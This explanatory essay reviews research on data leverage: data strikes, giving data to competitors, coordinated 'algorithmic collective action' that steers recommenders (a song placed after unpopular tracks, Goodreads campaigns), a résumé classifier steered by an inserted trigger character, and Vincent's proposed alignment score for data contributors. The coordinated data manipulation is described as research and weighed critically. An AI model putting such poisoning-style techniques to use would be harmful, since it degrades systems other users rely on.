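Vincent and Hecht (2021) tested the alternative to a strike in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* They imagined a large company with a full dataset and a small competitor with almost none. Some of the large company's users gave the competitor copies of their data, and both companies then trained the same kind of model.

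The researchers tried this with four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which images people would interact with on Pinterest, sorting pictures into ten categories, and recognising abusive comments. To compare the tasks, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the competitor had achieved:

(competitor's performance − baseline) / (large company's performance − baseline)

The baseline is the performance a company can reach with very little data. If a baseline company sorts 50% of pictures correctly, the large company 90% and the competitor 82%, the competitor has achieved 32/40, or 80%, of the large company's improvement over the baseline. The table shows what share of users, or of the data where the dataset didn't identify users, the competitor needed to reach three such levels.

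| Task | 50% of the way | 80% of the way | 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Pictures | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Contributions from 20% of users brought the competitor at least 80% of the way in every task and made its film predictions about as accurate as those of the best methods of 2008.

Giving data to a competitor can achieve more than withholding it, because a system improves most from the first data it gets. Suppose a recommender gets 80% of the way to its best performance with a fifth of the data, and 98% of the way with four-fifths. A competitor with no data would gain 80 percentage points if a fifth of users gave it their data, while the large company would lose only 2 if the same users deleted theirs. In the simulations, adding a strike by 30% of users narrowed the gap between the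 companies by at most another 5 percentage points. Judge Mehta relied on similar reasoning when he ordered Google to share its click data, although in that case a court chose the recipients.

For films and Pinterest, however, Vincent and Hecht got this result by testing each company's model only on people whose data it had. When they tested the models on everyone, the competitor's performance rose only in proportion to the number of contributors. If 20% of users gave it their data and the rest then switched to it, four out of five people would get unpersonalised recommendations until they supplied their own data. The picture and comment tasks didn't have this problem, because a system can recognise an abusive comment without knowing who is reading it.

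The percentages also depend on the baseline. The model for detecting abusive comments scored about 0.90 out of 1 with 1% of the data and 0.96 with 20%, so the competitor already had most of its ability to detect abuse before the campaign began.

A better model may not be enough. A competitor also needs money, and people may not want to leave a platform where all their friends are. If there is no competitor, people can only strike.

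### One song in 200 playlists

Strikers and contributors act on all their data at once, but a group can also pursue a narrower aim by coordinating small changes. Moritz Hardt and colleagues named this approach algorithmic collective action in 2023. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked whether fans could use it to get a new song recommended.

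They took a model that the music service Deezer had used for all its customers and trained it on a million playlists by American Spotify users. The model takes the beginning of a playlist and suggests songs to follow. Each fan added the new song to one playlist and changed nothing else, so the playlists remained pleasant to listen to.

The effect depended greatly on where the fans put the song. One successful method was to place it right after the least popular song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so the system had very little evidence about what should follow them, and a single playlist could determine its choice. Similarly, in the GroupLens example, Dev's rating counted in full because nobody else had read the article.

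The researchers measured amplification, which is the share of new playlists for which the system recommended the song, divided by the share of training playlists that fans had added it to.

| Share of playlists with the song | After an unpopular song | At a random position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 |

The first row represents about 200 playlists. An amplification of 22.8 means that the system recommended the song for about 46 of every 10,000 new playlists, compared with none without coordination. Larger groups did better with a second method, which placed the song before popular songs that many members had in their playlists.

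The fans need to know which songs are unpopular. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner collected stream counts from Spotify's website in 2024, long after people had made the playlists. Using these counts, a group controlling 1% of playlists still achieved over 85% of the effect it would have had with perfect information.

Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song the listener would have wanted. The displaced songs came from artists at all levels of popularity, and the fans' own recommendations were as good as before.

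Baumann and Mendler-Dünner suggest that an amplification of 25 might turn $40 in royalties into $1,000. They call this example purely illustrative, and it assumes that streams rise in proportion to recommendations. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't require a worthy cause. One person with hundreds of playlists could use it, and so could a star's fan club, which could probably recruit members more easily than an unknown singer could.

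### Mainstream readers and niche authors

On TikTok, some readers have organised to like and comment on posts about marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) examined when such a campaign could work. In their survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds.

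In their mathematical model, most users like popular items and a minority like niche ones. The system can learn only the strongest patterns in the ratings, so it leaves out the minority's tastes and recommends popular items to everyone. The system with one factor in the earlier example similarly learned the taste of three heavy raters and ignored a hundred other people.

The majority can help fans of a niche item by interacting with it more than they otherwise would. In a simplified example, suppose a system measures the strength of a pattern by adding up the squares of the ratings behind it, and drops any pattern weaker than 25. Sixteen fans who each give a book a score of 1 produce a strength of 16, so the system drops the pattern. If 100 mainstream readers each add a score of 0.4, they contribute 100 × 0.16 = 16, which raises the total to 32, and the system keeps it. But if they score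 the book too highly, the system may treat them as fans and start recommending niche books to them as well.

The researchers then simulated a campaign with records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to pick two books out of four for each reader, and chose ten authors whose books it rarely recommended when popular books were available. In the campaign, 80% of the readers of popular books each added one new book and at least one older book by these authors to their shelves.

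Before the campaign, the model picked the niche book in 47 of the 149 cases where the reader had wanted it. Picking at random would have been right about half the time, so the model was favouring popular books. In the mildest version of the campaign, it picked the niche book in 145 of those cases, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

These results are less impressive than they look. Each author had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test, and a real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The model may also have learned only that the ten books were popular, not who would like them, in which case it would recommend them to many people who didn't want them. The overall accuracy might not show this, because the wrong answers in the test were random books and would rarely have included one of the ten.

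Fedorova and colleagues point out that the operator may profit from such a campaign. Readers who protest by liking and commenting more also give the platform more engagement, which it can use to sell advertisements. The operator then has little reason to stop them and no reason to change its objective. The readers have changed which books the system recommends while helping it maximise the same objective as before.

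### Two campaigns at once

A platform may have more than one campaign at the same time. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, including Vincent, had two groups of MovieLens users each target ten films (*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, 2025). The groups had 10, 20 or 50 members, who could give their films the highest or lowest possible rating.

Two groups helped each other when both were promoting films or both were trying to push films down. When one group promoted its films and the other demoted a different set, each made the other less successful. This happened even though the researchers had built the groups around very different tastes. The size of a group mattered more than how similar its members were.

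The study's most striking result comes from a different kind of system, which sorts résumés by occupation. Two groups each added their own unusual character to their résumés to steer the system towards a particular occupation. Each group succeeded nearly 100% of the time when it acted alone, but the success rate could fall to about 25% when both acted. In one such case, the groups had chosen different characters and occupations, but the software converted both characters into the same symbol, so neither group could have discovered the problem by looking at the other's résumés.

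### From simulation to a live platform

All these experiments used stored data. Real campaigns, such as the one by readers on TikTok, have no comparison group, so nobody can say what people's feeds would have looked like without them. Fedorova and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they knew of no large-scale behavioural experiment on how people try to influence one another's feeds. In their playlist data from 2010 to 2017, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no sign that fans had already tried anything like their method. They left it to others to build an app that could organise such a campaign.

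An organiser would first have to persuade people to join. If a strike wins better privacy for all users, someone who kept her personalised recommendations throughout gets the same privacy as the strikers, so she has a strong incentive to let others strike for her. This is less of a problem when people give their data to a competitor that makes recommendations, because only contributors get personalised ones. But if the competitor detects abusive comments, people who gave it no data benefit just as much.

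The simulated strikes also assume that the operator deletes the strikers' old data and retrains its model from scratch. An operator that keeps the old model keeps much of what the model learned from that data, even if people have the right to get their records erased. Strikes should therefore work best where old data is of little use. A traffic app, for example, needs current data on where cars are, and a streaming service has no old ratings of a new series.

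Operators can prepare for a campaign too, since they have far better data than outside researchers and could simulate strikes in advance. They might also notice a song that suddenly appears in hundreds of playlists, even if each playlist looks natural. Vincent and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound because they couldn't measure indirect effects, such as customers leaving once recommendations get bad enough. But they also left out the operator's possible responses, such as switching to a method that needs less data, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than they estimated.

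Withholding or corrupting data may harm other people. A strike against a recommender gives some other users worse film recommendations, but a strike against a system that helps doctors could lead to missed diagnoses. For useful systems like this, Vincent and Hecht prefer giving data to a competitor. If a system is harmful in itself, such as discriminatory facial recognition, improving a competitor's version adds to the harm, and they think regulation is more promising. Withdrawing or vandalising Wikipedia articles would put pressure on many companies at once, but it would also harm readers worldwide.

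People with bad aims can use these tools too. In their 2021 framework, Vincent and colleagues note that hate groups already exploit gaps in search results by filling them with their own material. Data leverage could also give more influence to people who already have some, because those with spare time, technical skills and a fast internet connection can take part most easily.

Even with enough participants, organisers wouldn't know when they had done enough to make the operator give in. They can learn from a simulation that 30% of users would remove half the benefit of personalisation, but the operator gives in only if it expects to lose more by refusing. That depends on how many customers leave when recommendations get worse and how much those customers spend, and the operator holds most of those figures.

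## How did this research lead to the idea of aligning a system with its data contributors?

The simulations of strikes and campaigns estimated what would happen if enough people took part, but they couldn't show how many people were in a position to do so. Nicholas Vincent approached that question in his doctoral dissertation, finished in December 2022. He suggested that data might come to work as a kind of "voting credit", because people whose data a system depends on can influence what it becomes. He also saw that the votes could be very unequal. Some people contribute far more to Wikipedia than others, and he asked whether someone who supplies ten times as much data has ten times as much influence.

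On 24 February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wanted society to agree on very wide limits for how people may use AI and to leave individual users a lot of discretion within them. He also hoped for a global conversation about how to govern AI systems and share their benefits.

Vincent posted *Plural AI Data Alignment* on his blog on 1 March, five days later, and expanded it on 14 March. He wrote that discussion of OpenAI's essay prompted the post and that earlier work on search and recommendation influenced the idea. Altman's proposal would let users change how a chatbot behaves towards them, but Vincent was concerned with the people whose writing and clicks the chatbot learned from, some of whom never use it.

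### Three conditions and a score

Under Vincent's definition, a system is more aligned with a coalition if the members meet three conditions:

- They know how their data reaches the system (awareness).
- They can reason about how changing that flow might affect what the system can do (understanding).
- They are able to change the flow (agency).

A coalition can be any group of contributors, such as the members of a forum or the speakers of a language. Vincent proposes a threshold for each condition and scores a system by the fraction of contributors who meet all three:

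score(*S*, *C*) = (members of *C* who meet all three thresholds for system *S*) / (all members of *C*)

Suppose a search engine learns from two forums, one where programmers answer each other's questions and one for people with a rare illness. Each row of this table counts only people who also met the conditions in the rows above it.

| | Programmers | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 800 |
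| Aware of the data flow | 160 | 200 |
| Understand what changing it would do | 100 | 80 |
| Can change it | 50 | 40 |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Most of the patients don't know that the search engine copies their forum. Half of the programmers who understand the flow can't change it. If both forums gave every member a button to keep their posts out of the search engine, everyone who understands the flow could change it, and the scores would double to 0.5 and 0.1.

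To give the whole search engine a single score, someone would have to decide how much each group matters. The plain average of the two scores is 0.15, but counting every contributor equally gives 90 out of 1,000, or 0.09. Vincent therefore reads the scores more like a measure of inequality. The programmers are a fifth of the contributors but more than half of the people who can act, so control of this search engine is concentrated among them. In an extreme case, a woman trains a recommender at home on her own records. Vincent wouldn't simply call it unaligned, since it is very well aligned with one person.

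He suggests recalculating the scores about once a month and expects the capabilities of competing systems to rise and fall slowly as people redirect their data. If nothing ever changed, he would suspect that people weren't really governing the systems, much as one might worry about a democracy in which the same party always wins.

### Why contributors would need organisations

If a person's data reaches 100 companies, and checking and adjusting each flow takes half an hour a year, managing them all would take 50 hours a year. Vincent writes that an action doesn't count as agency if it is technically possible but too burdensome to carry out, so he expects people to need organisations that manage data on their behalf.

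His dissertation gives another reason. Researchers can measure what a person's data is worth to a system by retraining the system without that data and seeing how much worse it gets. They can't do this for every person in California. But if each Californian belonged to one of ten coalitions, ten experiments would show the effect of leaving each coalition out, and 1,024 would cover every combination. Members would then have some basis for judging what their coalition could achieve by withdrawing its data.

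These organisations make the score harder to define. If the 800 patients join a cooperative whose three analysts understand the data flow, either the three analysts or all 800 patients might count as meeting the condition of understanding. Counting only the analysts would give the cooperative almost no credit for doing what Vincent thinks is necessary, but counting all the patients would give credit for members who may have forgotten they joined.

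### Where the conditions came from

All three conditions draw on the earlier research. The studies of Wikipedia in search results traced how volunteers' writing reaches Google, and found that many searchers credited Google for it. The simulations of strikes and contributions estimated the effects of changing the data. The 2021 framework of data levers listed the ways people could make such changes. In his dissertation, Vincent described this work as first measuring the value of people's data so that they become aware of it, and then finding ways to turn that value into influence.

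The research on data labour appeared a few months after the post. It examines whether people know that a company captures their data and what the company does with it, which is much the same as the awareness condition. A summary of this research in *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study which found that Wikidata contributors would be less motivated if others used their contributions mainly for profit. This is some evidence that awareness can change what people do.

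The post's main innovation was to include this influence in the definition of alignment. The strike simulations had estimated how much worse a system would get if 30% of its users withdrew their ratings. The score measures how many users know enough to consider withdrawing and could do so without an unreasonable burden, so it can rise before anyone withdraws anything.

The dissertation also defines contributors unusually broadly. A piece of data belongs to anyone who can change it now, or who could have prevented or altered it by acting differently in the past. A blogger whose posts a company copied in 2015 is still a contributor, even if she can no longer get them back. If the score counts contributors this way, it includes her in the denominator but can never count her in the numerator for those posts. A company that learns mostly from old copies would then find it very hard to raise its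 score.

### Alignment without looking at the output

Vendrov and Nixon called a recommender better aligned if, among other things, it served people's considered preferences, and Stray and colleagues listed values that a recommender might promote. Judging a system by either standard requires looking at what it shows people, but Vincent's score doesn't depend on that. An excellent music service would score zero if its listeners didn't know that it recorded their plays, while a terrible one would score 1 if all its listeners understood how it used their data and could easily take the data elsewhere.

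Other researchers use "pluralistic" differently. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways a language model could serve people with diverse values. It could give several reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a particular perspective, or reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. If 70% of Dutch adults favour a law, about 70% of the answers from the third kind of model would favour it, even if no Dutch adult knew that the model had learned from them.

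OpenAI's method at the time was to train chatbots on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model then learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Joachims learned a ranking from pairs of search results in much the same way, except that he inferred preferences from clicks, while OpenAI asks people for them. Both systems learn the preferences of whoever supplied the comparisons.

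A company can broaden that group. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 25 ratings from each of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, 27,375 in total, to study how differences between groups of raters affect a model. Broadening the group can improve representation, but somebody else still chooses the questions and decides what to do when raters disagree. Under Vincent's definition, the raters would raise the score only if they knew where their ratings went, could judge what difference withholding them would make, and could withhold them or give them to someone else.

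### From control to benefit

No one seems to have published a critique of the post itself, but Vincent answers several objections in it, and later research is relevant to others. He acknowledges that his link between control and benefit rests on an assumption. He expects that people who understand how their data affects AI systems, and can easily redirect it, will over time strengthen the systems they support and weaken the others.

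*A short guide to data strikes* (Vincent, 2026) describes a boycott in early 2026, when members of the public reacted to OpenAI's and Anthropic's dealings with the US government. The organisers of the QuitGPT campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, and use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude appeared to surge. Vincent calls these signals noisy. Even 1.5 million would be a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. The campaign suggests that many people will change products over a company's conduct, but it gives little evidence of whether they thought about their data. The cancelled subscriptions may also have affected OpenAI sooner than the loss of data from users' conversations.

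Vincent also assumes that competing systems exist and writes that the definition is "not particularly useful" when one company dominates. Search is close to that situation, which is why Judge Mehta ordered Google to share data with its rivals. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) describes how dominant platforms use their control over data to lock people in and expand into neighbouring markets. A shopkeeper may know how to keep Google from copying her website, but if most of her customers find her through Google, she would lose too much business by doing so. Whether she has agency depends on how large a loss the threshold allows.

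The proposal is somewhat circular, because people's control over their data is supposed to help disperse power, but they need dispersed power to get that control. Vincent responds to the objection that hardly any system could meet his standards by saying that society must first improve transparency and teach people about data, and will probably also need to decentralise power. He adds that a society with highly concentrated power "does not permit data agency". Vincent recognises this feedback loop, which could work in people's favour once they had a little control, but the definition includes no way to get started in a market that one company already dominates.

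Control over data can also leave the operator's objective unchanged. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) distinguishes between storing creative work, circulating it and learning from it. Artists have organised cooperatives and trusts that deal with storage and circulation, but have yet to negotiate a say in what models learn. For example, a cooperative of musicians might decide which streaming services may train on its songs and still have no influence over whether a service maximises listening time. The cooperative could demand this influence as a condition of supplying the songs, but that would work only if the service needed them badly enough.

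### Whom the score counts

A person who supplies no data isn't in any coalition. For example, a navigation app may fill a quiet street with traffic even though none of the residents has ever used it. Their score would then be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. Vincent regards data governance as a complement to voting and legislation, so these residents would have to rely on those instead.

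The definition may also favour people who spend a lot of time online. Vincent writes that language models are probably "quite aligned to the heavy Internet user population", but this doesn't make the arrangement just. He mentions WebText, a training set that OpenAI built from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (points awarded by other users). Reddit users therefore helped determine which pages the training set included.

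But this judgement doesn't follow from his definition. Few of those Reddit users knew that their votes would help select training data, and they had no way to change the selection afterwards. So their score under his definition would be close to zero, even though the model may represent them well. Vincent seems to have slipped from asking who controls the data to asking whose data it is.

The score does limit the advantage of heavy users in one way, because it counts people regardless of how much data each of them supplies. The drawback is that it doesn't reflect how much damage those people could do by leaving. The programmers' forum scores 0.25 whether the 50 who can act wrote nine-tenths of its answers or a hundredth. Their leaving could seriously damage the search engine in the first case but would hardly affect it in the second.

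Somebody also has to choose the thresholds. A company might count contributors as aware if it has posted a video about its data, while a stricter judge might expect detailed documentation and a tool for exploring the dataset. Vincent expects technology companies to set the first thresholds and academics and activists to push for better ones, and he thinks this is a decent way to start. But it lets companies judge their own systems at first. In the forum example, a company that counted everyone who was merely aware would report scores of 0.8 and 0.25 instead of 0.25 and 0.05.

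Vincent says a weakness of his definition is that it isn't aimed at any specific harm. A hate group that understood exactly how its posts influenced a recommender, and could redirect them at will, would score high. The score would correctly measure the group's control, but the rest of the public would have good reason to want that control reduced.

### What the law lets people change

The number of people who can pass the agency threshold depends partly on their legal rights. The European Union gives people three relevant rights, two under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and one under the Digital Services Act.

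| Right | What a person can do | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure (GDPR) | Ask a company to delete her personal data | What a trained model has already learned from it |
| Portability (GDPR) | Take a copy of her data to another provider | The first company's copy |
| Feed without profiling (Digital Services Act) | Stop a large platform from ranking posts by her profile | The platform's collection of data about her |

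The GDPR's right to erasure would support a data strike, and its right to portability would support contributing data to a competitor, but both rights are limited. The GDPR covers only information about an identifiable person, so it may not help a programmer who posted anonymously about a software bug. The right to erasure has exceptions, and the right to portability applies only to data that the person provided.

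Feeds without profiling have recently become easier to use in the Netherlands. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom wanted Meta to respect users' choice of a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram. When Meta refused and talks failed, the group went to the District Court of Amsterdam, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports the court's findings that Facebook users had to go through a menu to reach the chronological view, that Facebook's Reels video feed had no version without profiling, and that Instagram's Android app hid the switch behind the logo.

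The choice also didn't last, and in October 2025 the court ordered Meta to keep a user's preferred feed when she moves to another part of the app or reopens it. The judges found that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* reports that Dutch users have been able to switch permanently since 1 January 2026, though Meta has appealed. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, filed a similar complaint against YouTube. It calls YouTube's option without profiling counterintuitive and hard to reach (EDRi, 2026).

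Even a perfect switch for turning off profiling would achieve little for Vincent's purposes. A user who turns off profiling changes what she sees, but the option doesn't require Meta to stop recording what she reads or learning from it to rank posts for other people. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (2024) drew a similar distinction, describing it as unclear whether the European Commission would go beyond transparency and safety and seek alternatives that gave users more direct control over the data recommenders use.

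There is little public evidence on how many people use any of these rights. In the study of former Grindr users, only a minority tried to close their accounts or remove their data, which suggests that many people don't bother even when they are unhappy enough to leave. If the score counts everyone who has a right, it may be high in Europe even though hardly any data moves. Vincent assumes that people will act once acting is easy, and the Dutch order could help test a small part of that assumption if Meta published how many users had switched.

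### Contributors to language models

Vincent has since applied the same ideas to chatbots in *Google and TikTok rank bundles of information; ChatGPT ranks grains* (2025), which treats a chatbot's answer as a successor to the list of search results. A search engine ranks whole pages, which he calls bundles. A language model selects one small piece of text after another, and the pieces may draw on the work of thousands of people. This lets it write a poem on request but makes it hard to tell where an answer came from. An author can search Google to see whether her page appears, but she can't easily check whether a chatbot is using her work, so even awareness becomes harder to achieve.

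The size of a dataset is another obstacle, because each person's data matters less as more people contribute. *A short guide to data strikes*, by Vincent, illustrates this with invented numbers. If only ten people contribute to a dataset, one person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%. With ten million contributors, the same person might add 0.001 points. But Vincent thinks small groups keep their influence where data is scarce. A model's training data may include millions of recipes, while only ten people in the world can judge its answers about some obscure medical procedure. A company needs such people to test its model as well as to train it, and Vincent expects that refusing to test it would be especially powerful in the short term.

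Vincent also argues that switching products is now easy. Chat histories are mostly text, so people can export them, and some services let a person use several companies' models through one interface. He advises readers to opt out of training by default, export valuable conversations and consider changing products occasionally. Companies may respond with features that make leaving harder, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, though he suspects that a capable chatbot could help its user move those memories elsewhere.

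In the same post he writes that people don't need much "data literacy" to take these simple steps. This advice is sensible but differs from his 2023 definition. Someone who ticks the opt-out box because a friend told her to has used her agency to change her data flow, but she wouldn't count toward the score because she doesn't understand what the change will do.

### Taking conversations to another model

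In *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025) simulated how users who are badly served by one chatbot could pool their exported conversations and use them to train a smaller model that suits them better. They argue that the intermediate reasoning some chatbots produce before answering is also the user's personal data, and that European and Quebec law lets users take it with them. This is open to dispute, because the GDPR's right to portability covers data that a person has provided, and a company could say that its own model produced the reasoning.

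The researchers used four sets of test questions, including one of maths problems and one of true-or-false questions, to represent four communities. They had a large model, Llama 3 70B, answer the questions and trained a much smaller one on the results. Every community did better on its own questions when it pooled its data with another community than when it trained alone, and the maths community gained most. Including the reasoning in the training data helped a lot with common-sense questions but hardly at all with maths. Summaries of the reasoning worked about as well as the full text, which matters because contributors may prefer to share less for privacy.

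Pooling helped the true-or-false community only when its own questions were part of the training data. A model trained only on multiple-choice questions failed completely on true-or-false ones. The experiment also involved no real users, whose questions are much messier. Libon and colleagues point out that a company could resist by altering its model's output so that other models learn less from it.

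### Bargaining as a group

By 2025 Vincent was putting more emphasis on organisations than on informed individuals. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from the old economic problem that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Patents, copyright, secrecy and public funding have kept people producing it anyway. They argue that AI weakens some of these protections because it cheaply extracts the useful content from published work.

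To remedy this, they propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over pay, reporting and permitted uses. They write that information is currently either private or public, and that public information most helps those with the capital to exploit it. A trusted representative could hold information for a large group and release it on agreed terms. This would give contributors a say in both what data a company gets and what it does with a model.

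One obstacle is competition law. If twenty rival newspapers jointly refuse to license their articles, a regulator may treat them as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission to declare such joint bargaining legal, though they acknowledge in a footnote that contributors could form harmful cartels too. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because they think AI companies have too much political influence and countries would struggle to coordinate. They think openly available models wouldn't be enough either if the best models stay closed or if it takes a lot of capital to profit from open ones. They say less about how members would hold their representatives to account, which matters if most members never look at what the organisation does.

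Interviews suggest that many contributors would welcome some such representation. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes the "reluctant data contributor", someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if properly informed and given the chance. Some interviewees knew that companies were using their data, including a volunteer moderator of an online community who did not want this but had little power to stop it. Often such people's only remedy was to give up the service. They meet Vincent's condition of awareness but not that of agency, so greater transparency alone would leave their score at zero.

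### Attempts to measure it

Nobody seems to have published Vincent's score for a real system, and the closest existing measures assess something different. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that projects such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index evaluate what developers disclose. A company could do well on such an index by publishing a full account of its training data, even if none of the people who contributed the data ever read it.

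Vincent himself worked on a different measure in *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024), which proposes a way to calculate how far a platform lets people pull the information they want into view, and how far it lets others, such as advertisers, push information at them. This "attentional agency" concerns the information that reaches a user, whereas the 2023 score concerns the data collected from her. A user could fully control her feed without having any control over the platform's records of what she reads.

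Before a survey could ask contributors what they know and what they can do, someone would have to identify them. In his post, Vincent suggested attaching data to communities instead of individuals, since a forum's name often survives when its members' names don't. In *On healthy data flow in the AI age* (April 2026), he proposed standard records that would link training data and the work of human evaluators to the outputs of AI systems. If companies adopted such records, they could at least provide a count of contributors.
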